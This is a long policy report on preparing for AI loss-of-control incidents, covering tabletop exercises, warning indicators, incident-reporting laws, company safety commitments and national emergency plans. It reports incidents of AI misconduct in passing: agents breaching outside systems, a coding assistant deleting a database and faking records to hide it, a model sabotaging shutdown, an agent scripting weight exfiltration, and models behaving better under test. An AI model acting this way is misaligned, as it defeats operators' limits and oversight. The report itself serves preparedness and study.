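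Players wanted to attack the agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. They had no rules of engagement for such an opponent. Some wanted the public to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Players also doubted that the government could analyse the agents quickly without outside experts, since most people with the necessary skills work for AI companies.

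At the end, the facilitator asked players to reconsider their first decisions given what they had learned. RAND's analysts compared the notes from all four sessions and listed the capabilities and plans that players had wanted. The scenario arguably made attribution too easy. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI took nine days to identify its own agents, even though it had their records.

### The companies' own rehearsals

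In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios in October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately preparing for the public and political backlash after a catastrophe. They considered a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water the most likely event. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major incident within six to twelve months.

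An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's teams work through a range of scenarios, which "are not treated as inevitable" but help it prepare for different circumstances. The statement did not mention a political revolt. Anthropic declined to comment.

According to Curi, the planners expected Democrats to gain power in the midterm elections and move quickly to shut down AI after a disaster. They also foresaw obstacles: Congress might lack the expertise, a slowdown could damage an economy that depends heavily on AI investment, and anyone can already download capable models. The planners therefore focused on educating members of Congress. Executives thought regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but wanted to influence the laws politicians would turn to after the first catastrophe.

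Critics could again call this regulatory capture, because companies are preparing to shape the rules that would follow their own failures. After a disaster, hurried legislators may adopt whichever proposal is ready, and the companies can afford to prepare one for every kind of disaster.

Legislators will need technical advice. One bipartisan proposal would require a kill switch for advanced AI, but experts doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems. Company engineers may know best why such a measure would fail, but relying on their advice is riskiest when no other detailed advice is available at the start of a crisis. Companies could reduce this risk by publishing their proposals now, so that independent experts have time to examine them.

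Private rehearsals also do little to help companies coordinate, because rivals do not learn what each has decided to do after a major attack. A joint exercise could make their intentions common knowledge, at least among the participants, though players may cooperate more in a game than they would with revenue at stake.

### How much weight the results can bear

Exercises are most convincing when they reveal that something is missing. For example, a single session can show that nobody knows whom to call in Beijing. Officials can check this afterwards, so it hardly matters whether the players behaved realistically.

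Claims about what groups usually do need evidence from more sessions. All four Robot Insurgency groups raised attribution. If only half of all such groups would do so, all four would raise it by chance about 6% of the time. But only two groups discussed how the public would react, and with so few sessions the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The scenario also influenced what the players noticed. Its writers had left out the attacker's identity, so the players were bound to want better attribution.

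Small changes to the rules can matter even more. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a game in which AI models played two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The models avoided war when they set their own aims, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. When the organisers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, it used nuclear weapons. The organisers ran each version only a few times, and human players might have acted differently. But if the organisers had tried only one version, they could have drawn the wrong conclusion about how readily the players would escalate.

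No exercise can show how likely a crisis is. Every Robot Insurgency group faced uncontrolled AI agents because RAND had written them into the scenario. More sessions would only reveal more about how people respond to that scenario. Girven describes the aim of RAND's series as "not prediction but preparedness".

Exercises are also weak evidence of what real leaders would do. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four Robot Insurgency sessions, and analysts filled the rest. In one session, only one of the 12 players was a current or former official. Even a former cabinet member has little to lose in a two-hour game, but a leader in a real crisis might hesitate to shut down a power grid or share intelligence with a rival. Most RAND players also played the same side, so nobody tested how Chinese officials would answer a call for help.

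### Whether exercises have changed any plans

A few exercises have led to concrete changes. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook on how companies and agencies should share information about AI security incidents, drawing on its two exercises from 2024. In September 2025, a US Army exercise with about 15 chief executives launched Project ARIA, a programme to bring AI into the Army more quickly.

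The Army brought 14 cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon for a second exercise in April 2026. They faced an opponent whose AI adapted its attacks faster than human defenders could respond. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, left with 19 points to consider, and the Army planned to start testing promising tools within 30 to 90 days, according to EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, which reproduces the Army's account. These exercises were partly a way to find technology to buy, and several participating companies sell such technology, but buying better tools would not settle who has the power to shut down a privately owned data centre.

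There seems to be no public example of an exercise leading a government to rewrite an emergency plan for loss of control. Smith and colleagues list five playbooks that players wanted, including one for international cooperation and one for shutting down vulnerable infrastructure, but do not report that any agency has written them. RAND planned to run the scenario again with some of the missing capabilities in place, and to have players criticise draft playbooks. Comparing those sessions with the original four could show a government which preparations would help most before it pays for them.

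## Warning indicators, thresholds and reporting duties

In RAND's games, a facilitator told the players about each crisis. In a real crisis, someone must first notice the signs, judge them serious and tell others. Governments and companies have prepared for this with lists of indicators, reporting duties and if-then commitments, which are promises to take a specified action if a specified sign appears.

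### Seven indicators of loss of control

During the Cold War, American intelligence analysts listed the troop movements and weapons build-ups they would expect to see before an attack, then watched for them. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies this method to AI. The report, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, draws on four closed meetings with AI companies and researchers and on two tabletop exercises. In the report, an indicator is a behaviour that could signal progress towards a loss of control, and an indication is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred.

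| Indicator | Meaning | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursuing hidden goals while appearing to comply | Missing, inconsistent or invented reasoning |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users, operators or other AI systems | Behaviour that varies with how easily a person can be influenced |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs in people | Different answers in tests and in real use |
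| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Hidden errors, or a return to old behaviour after a safety update |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, tools or help beyond set limits | Unexpected network connections or requests for permission |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing the wrong goal | Success in training but harmful results in new situations |
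| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing safe behaviour | Unlogged changes to the model |

IST found evidence of all seven. In one 2025 case, an AI coding assistant deleted a live database after repeated instructions to change nothing, then created more than 4,000 fake records to hide the loss. In tests by Palisade Research, a safety organisation, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs.

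Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say who should watch for each indicator. IST plans to keep monitoring all of them, but a think tank can see only what others publish or tell it. Developers are best placed to watch for scheming and drift, because the evidence is in a model's written reasoning and training records. Customers may notice a change in a model's behaviour, and the owner of an outside system may notice an intruder. Unless these groups share what they notice, each could see one indicator and dismiss it.

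The report also proposes a scale of warning levels, modelled partly on Britain's terrorism threat levels.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | None |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same behaviour |
| 3, high | Similar incidents across different uses, or two indicators in one system |
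| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment, measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Failed controls and harm on a large scale |

No level on the scale triggers a particular response. The scale is meant to help companies and officials agree on responses beforehand, and IST promises later publications on how to reduce the risk. Until somebody adds those responses, governments could hear that the world had reached level 4 and not know how to act, as most did not after the WHO's declaration in January 2020.

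People might also disagree about the level. IST classed the deleted database as a case of deception, self-preservation and scheming. The case therefore combined three indicators with concealment and measurable harm, all of which appear under level 4. But it was also an isolated incident in real use, which belongs under level 2. The report does not make clear how many of a level's conditions must be met, and it takes no position on the current level.

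In the opinion article *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), a former head of CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, proposes that technical leaders from the AI companies meet senior intelligence and security officials every week. They would examine incidents, near-misses and new abilities, and ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was. Their classified assessment would go to one White House official with the power to order more tests or convene an emergency response. The former director thinks this would need no new law or agency.

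Such a council would create common knowledge only among those who attend. Everyone else, including state governments and most foreign governments, would learn nothing unless the White House told them.

### Control incidents and near-misses

On 16 October 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. The document calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, because a recent executive order directs agencies to use that term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The document's definitions therefore cover more than superhuman systems.

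A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures. These can be implicit, but the operator must have imposed them to set the limits of the task or ensure human oversight. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

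National Law Review contrasts this with the legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the AI system causes the trouble. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network, or only a control incident, as when an agent makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery in a way nobody approved.

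An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. This excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The distinction helps investigators separate cases where an agent departed from its task from cases where it followed an attacker's instructions. But they may not know which of these happened when they first have to decide whether to report.

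The reporting practices cover three audiences:

- **Affected parties.** Developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those who were only a stepping stone to the final target, and give their security teams timelines and transcripts.
- **Government.** After making any reports that the law requires, developers should voluntarily tell NIST's AI centre and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses. These reports should describe what the agent did without permission and explain why, as well as which systems it entered.
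- **The public.** Developers should publish details where appropriate and, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, "as early as feasible".

The third practice would do most to create common knowledge, but it leaves the timing to the developer. Given how long some disclosures took in 2026, "feasible" could mean a day or several months.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues that NIST's guidance is written mainly for AI developers. By his count, about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four companies disclosed between July and October reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or testing an agent when it was hit. The guidance tells developers to notify such victims but gives victims little help in detecting an intrusion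 themselves, which matters because in the Hugging Face case the victim noticed first. Mitiga sells services of this kind, so its co-founder has an interest in the conclusion.

NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish incident reporting from information sharing. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. If five companies report the same problem to a government, each can still believe it is the only one affected. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to study what AI-specific sharing and reporting should look like.

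A 2022 federal law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that the final rule was still under White House review on 11 November. That month, the Senate was also considering a 72-hour reporting duty for the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

### What the law requires

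Legislators elsewhere have gone further. The table compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice, and China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents.

| Rules | Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline | Who else sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Other authorities if the office passes it on; the public gets an anonymised yearly summary |
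| New York, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Much the same incidents as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Mainly other authorities |
| EU | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Authorities bound by confidentiality |
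| China | Network operators, including AI companies | Cybersecurity incidents above a set severity | Usually the provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Higher authorities, and the police if they suspect a crime |

Definitions of a reportable incident matter more than reporting deadlines, although deadlines are the easiest feature to compare. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two involve death or bodily injury, caused by unauthorised access to a model's weights or by the developer losing control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

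The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and caused no catastrophe, so it could have qualified only as deception of the developer. A law that focuses on serious harm can easily exclude incidents that warn of such harm without causing it.

European law also defines reportable incidents by the harm they cause, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the company, and gives developers five days to report them. Signing the code is voluntary, and developers that have not signed must still report serious incidents "without undue delay", but they are not bound by the code's fixed deadlines.

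China's deadlines are by far the shortest. They apply to cybersecurity incidents in general, so they might not cover an AI agent that misbehaved without damaging a network or leaking data. Providers of generative AI services must separately report illegal content that their systems produce.

Under all four sets of rules, information goes mainly to authorities. None requires a developer to tell its rivals promptly about a newly discovered danger, even though those rivals may be about to run the same risk.

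### One near-miss under each set of rules

Suppose a Californian company is training a new version of a model it already sells in Europe. One night an agent reads a log file, which it has permission to do, and finds a password for the server that holds the model's weights. The agent writes a script to copy the weights to an outside computer, but the training run ends on schedule before the script starts. An engineer finds the script the next morning. The password was in the log because of a fault in a logging program that several rivals also use.

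The table shows what the company would have to report, and how the answer would change if the agent had gone further.

| Rules | Script never ran | Agent also disguised the script to fool a monitor | Script ran and the weights left the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Nothing | Possibly, within 15 days | Only if someone was hurt or the agent deceived the company |
| New York, from 2027 | Nothing | Possibly, within 72 hours | Much as in California |
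| EU code | Nothing | Probably nothing | Yes, within 5 days |
| China, if the company were Chinese | Nothing | Probably nothing | Within 4 hours if the loss was severe enough |
| US federal guidance | Voluntary report of a near-miss | Voluntary report of a control incident | Voluntary report of a control incident |

In the original version, no law requires the company to tell anyone about this event. Large developers must regularly send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, so the event might eventually appear in one in general terms. An employee who considered the event a serious danger to the public could also contact the state attorney general, and SB 53 would protect her from retaliation if her belief was reasonable.

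If the company followed the federal guidance, NIST and the NSA would hear about the script. The maker of the logging program might too, since the guidance recommends sharing lessons with suppliers. But the rivals that use the same program would learn of the fault only if one of these parties told them. Even then, each rival might not know whether the others had been told. The fault in the logging program would be the most useful thing for them to know about, and the company could disclose it without revealing anything about its model.

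### If-then commitments

A report doesn't determine what its recipient will do, so developers have tried to settle part of the response in advance through their safety policies. A company describes a dangerous ability, tests each new model for it, and promises specific safeguards if a model has it. OpenAI, for example, uses two thresholds. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level, which could open up new routes to severe harm, also needs safeguards during development.

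Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels serve a similar purpose. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that in September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its policy to cover models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

Tests do not always show whether a model has reached a threshold, so companies also need a rule for doubtful cases. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. A company that required proof would have released the same model without those protections.

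In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company now relies more on published plans for its safety work and on reports about the risks of its models.

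The argument for the change is reasonable. If one careful developer stops while the others continue, the danger remains and that developer loses influence over how the technology develops. But the new condition, a significant lead, is least likely to hold when the race is closest. Suppose three companies with the same policy are a month apart, and all three have models they cannot make safe. None has a significant lead, so none has promised to pause. If one company is eight months ahead, it may stop for a while, but its reason to stay stopped weakens as the others catch up.

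Anthropic's old promise to pause could have encouraged rivals to pause in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic could have kept more of this benefit by tying its pause to what rivals did, for instance by promising to stop if two named competitors also stopped. Each company could then commit without risking pausing alone.

Anthropic still paused some of its riskier training later in 2026, after dropping the promise. But rivals could not have planned for that pause, because Anthropic had not told them which events would cause one.

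### The coordination gap

Most safety policies concern what one company will do to prevent a disaster. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam argues that they neglect what many organisations would have to do together if prevention failed. The paper gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems but fails to improve itself. Existing policies have no explicit trigger for this, and no agreed division of work among the developer, the cloud companies and the government.

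He thinks the neglect arises because a company that slows its development or keeps an emergency team on standby bears the cost, while the benefit is spread across society. If each of ten companies can spend 4 on preparing for joint emergencies, and each company's preparation is worth 1 to every one of the ten, then when all of them prepare, each receives 10 and ends up 6 better off. But whatever the others do, a company that prepares spends 4 on something worth only 1 to itself, so none of them will prepare if left alone.

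Vagueness can also be useful to a company, because a published trigger limits its managers' freedom and weakens its position in negotiations with regulators and competitors.

Mengesha proposes that organisations exchange their if-then plans before a crisis, including the reasoning that leads from a warning sign to a decision. A public authority would keep a Scenario Response Registry, and an independent panel would choose the scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps and overlaps between the plans.

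If a stolen model were running on rented servers, its developer might plan to ask the cloud company to close the thief's account within an hour, while the cloud company might plan to close accounts only after a court order. Each plan looks sensible alone, and only someone who read both would see that the model could keep running for days.

The registry could also make cooperation easier in an assurance game, because a dated, detailed plan with a budget is better evidence that others will act than a general expression of support. Mengesha compares his proposal with the international health rules, which he says create common knowledge through compulsory warnings. COVID-19 supports his proposal in a different way, because governments had the warning but lacked agreed plans.

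Mengesha suggests that transparency without legal commitment may be enough to improve coordination substantially. This does not fit well with his own explanation of the problem, which is that companies underinvest because others receive most of the benefit. These companies are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, and seeing each other's plans does not change what preparation costs them. Transparency should help more later, when organisations that already have the staff and equipment must decide whether to act together.

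The proposed incentives address the earlier choice of whether to prepare. A company with a good plan could gain access to public computing power, government contracts or lighter regulation, and a company that ignored its own trigger could lose a deposit. In the example, a reward worth more than 3 would make preparing worthwhile. The full scheme would need much more than an exchange of documents, because somebody would have to fund and enforce these incentives.

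He accepts that a worldwide registry is unrealistic for now and suggests starting within one country, between two allies, or in a single industry. The minimum would be a set of scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans, and regular tabletop exercises.

### Secrecy and liability

A detailed plan could help the people it is meant to stop. If an attacker knew that a cloud company acted only when a customer's use of computing power passed a certain threshold, they could stay just below it. Plans may also reveal what a company's models can do. Mengesha would therefore publish the scenarios more widely but restrict the plans to the authority and the organisations that need them.

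If access to the plans is restricted, those who must act can still have common knowledge of them, provided that each participant knows who else has read them. Restricted access does less to reassure outsiders. It also allows selective disclosure between rivals, since a company could file the plans that make it look careful and keep its more awkward calculations private.

Companies also have legal reasons to say little. According to National Law Review, the new definitions of control incidents and near-misses are likely to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. Courts could also adopt the voluntary practices as the standard for judging whether a developer was careful. A company that records its near-misses may therefore create evidence against itself, which a less careful company would avoid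 by recording none.

The guidance does not cover legal privilege, which protects some communications with lawyers from disclosure. National Law Review advises companies to conduct investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. This is sensible for a company that expects to be sued, but it gives engineers a reason to check with lawyers before warning anyone outside the company.

Congress protected companies' good-faith statements about their readiness for the year-2000 problem. A similar law could partly reduce the legal risk of reporting AI near misses by stopping plaintiffs from using a prompt report as evidence of negligence. It could still leave companies liable for the harm itself, so that they couldn't escape responsibility for an accident by reporting it.

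### Gaming and alarm fatigue

Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. A developer could test a model less thoroughly, interpret an ambiguous result in its own favour or decide that an agent's actions were not "significant". The model may also behave better when it detects a test, so even an honest company could record a score that is too low. A slow investigation can also delay a report if the reporting period starts only when the company decides that an incident has occurred. New York's law limits this delay by also starting the period once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred.

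Mengesha warns that organisations may file impressive response plans that they cannot or do not intend to carry out, and that everyone may then feel safer than they are. Unannounced drills could expose some of these plans. For instance, an authority could call a cloud company at night and measure how long it takes to reach someone with the power to close an account.

Lower thresholds would catch more dangers but produce more false alarms. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 agents a day, ten of which do something dangerous. A monitor with a low threshold catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. A monitor with a higher threshold wrongly flags only 0.1% but catches six.

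| | Sensitive monitor | Stricter monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Real dangers caught | 9 | 6 |
| False alarms | About 100 | About 10 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 8% | 38% |

Staff who find that 92 of every 100 alarms are false may start closing them without checking them properly. OpenAI's staff had an alarm two weeks before the Hugging Face breach and let the test continue. Staff would examine the stricter monitor's alarms more closely, but it would miss four dangerous agents a day instead of one.

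Some of IST's indicators could cause the same fatigue. IST counts insecure code from AI assistants as a form of goal misgeneralisation, and cites a study that found vulnerabilities in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. An indicator that is present every day cannot signal a change unless someone tracks how often it occurs and issues an alert only when the rate rises.

Authorities could handle urgent incidents, such as a model escaping, by telephone within the hour, and put near-misses in a monthly summary sent to every developer at the same time. One stray password in a log would attract little notice, but if three companies reported the same problem in one month, all of them would see that the fault was in the program they shared.

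## National emergency plans and coordination within government

Once a government learns of a serious AI incident, officials need to know who is in charge and what that person can order. A contingency plan should settle six questions in advance.

| Question | Example of an answer |
|---|---|
| Who declares an emergency, and on what evidence? | The head of government, once two agencies agree that a model is running outside its developer's control |
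| Who leads the response? | One named minister, with a named deputy |
| Whom must the lead call? | The cyber and health agencies, the developer and the large cloud companies |
| Which powers apply? | An order to isolate particular servers for 72 hours |
| Who speaks to the public? | The lead minister, alongside a technical adviser |
| When does the emergency end? | After 14 days, unless parliament votes to extend it |

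The agencies' plans also have to be consistent with each other. If the interior ministry's plan puts the interior minister in charge and the cyber agency's plan puts its own director in charge, a cloud company could receive contradictory orders within the same hour. The plan therefore needs to be common knowledge among everyone who would carry it out, including the companies.

### Three emergencies imagined in 2024

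Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, examined how well the US federal government could detect and respond to three invented emergencies.

In the first scenario, an AI company uses a new model to automate much of its own research, which speeds up the work about tenfold. Tests suggest the model will soon be able to deceive the scientists who oversee it. The safety team asks for a slowdown, but the company's leaders refuse because a less careful rival might build an equally powerful system. Some employees would warn the government if they knew whom to contact. Within days or months, the model surpasses the best human scientists and the company loses control of it.

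In the second emergency, a developer plans to pause work on a similar model until it has better safeguards, but a foreign state steals the weights with an insider's help. In the third, a company publishes the weights of a model that should refuse questions about biological weapons, and users find a way around the safeguards.

In the first case, the paper recommends that, within 48 hours of detecting the warning signs, the government halt development of the model, secure the weights and bring AI experts together with national security experts. Over the following weeks to years, the United States might nationalise the most advanced AI development and explore a treaty with China. For stolen weights, the paper focuses on prevention, since the government would have few options after the theft.

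The 48 hours would start only when someone recognised the warning signs. An OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet about six weeks before the Hugging Face breach, so a fast official response would have helped little unless that team had known to report what it saw.

The table compares nine of the ten proposals made by Wasil and colleagues with what the United States had in late 2026. It omits the one on coordination with other countries.

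| Proposal | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regular interviews with employees of frontier developers | No public sign of a programme |
| A hotline staffed by experts on AI and national security | Officials are designing a system for early warnings from companies |
| Government auditors inside AI companies | Private evaluators, under voluntary agreements |
| An AI emergency preparedness unit | A temporary task force and a Pentagon committee |
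| More expertise and awareness of threats | Some exercises and briefings |
| Plans for particular scenarios, with triggers | No public plan |
| Regular drills | Occasional exercises, many of them run by think tanks |
| Protection of model weights | Mostly left to developers |
| A clearer division of responsibilities | Several new bodies with overlapping tasks |

The Pentagon committee only partly matches the proposed unit. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* required the defence secretary to establish it by 1 April 2026, with members including the deputy defence secretary and the vice chiefs of the armed services. The committee could prepare the armed forces for advanced AI, but a national emergency would also involve hospitals, power companies and state governments.

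One source of warnings that the paper relied on no longer exists. A 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. His June 2026 order is based on cooperation instead. Its tasks include a voluntary framework for giving the government access to new models before release, according to the Congressional Research Service.

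### RAND's findings on loss of control

In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined how governments and companies would detect a loss of control incident, escalate it to people with more authority, and contain it. They concluded that loss of control was becoming more plausible and that nobody had dealt with the risk.

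Detecting a loss of control is harder because governments and developers have not agreed on which abilities could lead to one, how safeguards would affect those abilities, or which warning signs are best. Detection also depends on developers' own tests and monitoring, which independent evaluators seldom check. Anyone can modify an openly available model without telling its developer.

The report defines loss of control as any situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. A stricter definition also requires that regaining control be very costly or impossible. Two officials could therefore agree on every fact about the Hugging Face breach and still disagree about whether it was a loss of control.

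The RAND researchers found no consistent approach to escalation in companies' safety policies, and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response to an incident. An engineer who finds an escaped agent may know which manager to call, but neither can tell when the government should take over.

Containment depends on speed, because it may fail altogether if a system has gained control of substantial resources before anyone notices. Ordinary security tools, such as firewalls and malware detection, are essential but may not be enough. Somani and colleagues therefore want developers to prepare fast, flexible containment measures, and they call for more research on methods that would work.

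Their other recommendations include a shared definition with detection criteria, better benchmarks, tracking of computing resources, regular training in escalation, mandatory reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger model weight security. California has since adopted mandatory reporting and whistleblower protection. Federal agencies have defined control incidents, but the definition is too broad to determine when an incident becomes an emergency.

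### Where to set the trigger

One possible threshold is the economic damage that US agencies already require before they treat a disaster as national in scale. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes degrees of loss of control. The mildest, "deviation", causes some harm or inconvenience but less economic damage than that threshold. In "bounded" loss of control, the damage is great and the system is difficult but not impossible to contain.

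A damage threshold for starting an emergency response is fairly objective, but it may be reached too late. Suppose an escaped AI system causes $1 million of damage on the first day and the total doubles daily. A government that waited for $1 billion of damage would start responding about ten days later. With a $10 million threshold, it would respond more than six days earlier, but it would also respond to many incidents that would have stopped on their own.

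Governments can reduce this conflict by using different triggers for different measures. Calling the developer, the cloud companies and the relevant agencies into a meeting causes little disruption, so a credible report should be enough. Ordering a company to shut down a service that hospitals use could do serious harm, so it should require stronger evidence. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) similarly matches three classes of severity to sets of scenarios, so that the response is proportionate.

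### China and Australia

China has gone furthest in writing AI into its emergency plans. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 put "artificial intelligence security" on a list of areas for monitoring and prevention, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Two months later President Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response for AI.

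In September 2025, a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for companies that provide generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They divide the work into four phases: preparing for incidents, watching for them, responding and recovering.

The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) calls China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. This is generous, because the general plan only lists AI, without explaining how to shut down an escaped model, and the guidelines are for companies. Zhang and colleagues point out that China's AI rules mainly address harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. Their proposal that developers commit in advance to safeguards for dangerous abilities would strengthen the first two phases, but China would still need detailed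 arrangements for response and rescue.

Australia decided in its National AI Plan of December 2025 to handle AI incidents through its existing crisis framework. That framework assigns a leader and a plan to each kind of hazard. For cyber incidents, the minister for cybersecurity is in charge, Home Affairs officials coordinate the response, and a separate cyber plan sets out what to do.

The Strategist argues that many AI incidents would not fit Australia's definition of a cyber incident, which is based on effects on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. An AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon affects none of these. Officials who treated this as a cyber incident could call the wrong experts and follow the wrong plan.

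The article recommends a separate AI crisis plan that specifies who can authorise each measure, such as restricting access to a model, undoing an update or isolating a system. It also recommends introducing AI developers and data centre operators to the officials who coordinate national emergencies, because most of them have never worked together. Its third recommendation is to review the law on critical infrastructure, which does not treat the computing behind frontier AI as a distinct source of risk.

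Australia's best-known AI incident so far, in which OpenAI's agents entered the Medicare portal without permission, would probably have fitted the existing category, because unauthorised access to a government system is a familiar kind of cyber incident. The government's difficulty was that it took a long time to hear about the intrusion. A new category would not have shortened that delay, but better contacts with developers might have.

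### Britain and the United States

In Britain, the department responsible for a hazard normally leads the response. When an emergency involves several departments, ministers meet in the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms (COBR). The 2023 National Risk Register treated AI mainly as a chronic, or long-term, risk but had separate entries for cyberattacks on infrastructure. An AI-enabled attack on the power grid would therefore fit an existing plan. No public document seems to name a lead department for a model that has escaped but not yet damaged anything.

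The UK AI Security Institute worked with RAND and a Canadian research institute on table-top exercises for the governments of Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of the cabinet, according to *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026).

The United States has a detailed plan for cyber incidents. A 2016 presidential directive put the Justice Department, acting through the FBI, in charge of investigating significant incidents and the Department of Homeland Security in charge of helping victims. Officials rate each incident from 0 to 5 by its likely effect on matters such as public safety and the economy, and those rated 3 or higher count as significant. But the directive defines cyber incidents by harm to computers and information, so it has the same gap as Australia's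 framework.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which covers AI in general, on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. It has three committees, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

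| Committee | Leader | Leader's main job |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and response | Emil Michael | Technology chief at the Pentagon |
| Critical infrastructure | Scott Kupor | Head of the federal personnel office |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |

Michael's committee is to design a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and similar problems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force's leaders also told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

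The Super Intelligence Force will mainly study the problem. Its charter lasts 120 days, so its report to Trump is due by about 12 February 2027. Science advisers to the president will contribute a study of cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* describes a review of how the government could respond better under its existing powers. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

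That could change, because the charter reportedly raises the question of whether companies should be legally required to report breaches. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also quotes Democratic critics. Representative Lori Trahan said the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would offer real protection or only good publicity. The 120-day limit supports Trahan's point, since the Force could have closed before an emergency in March 2027.

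The next table compares the four countries, as far as public documents allow.

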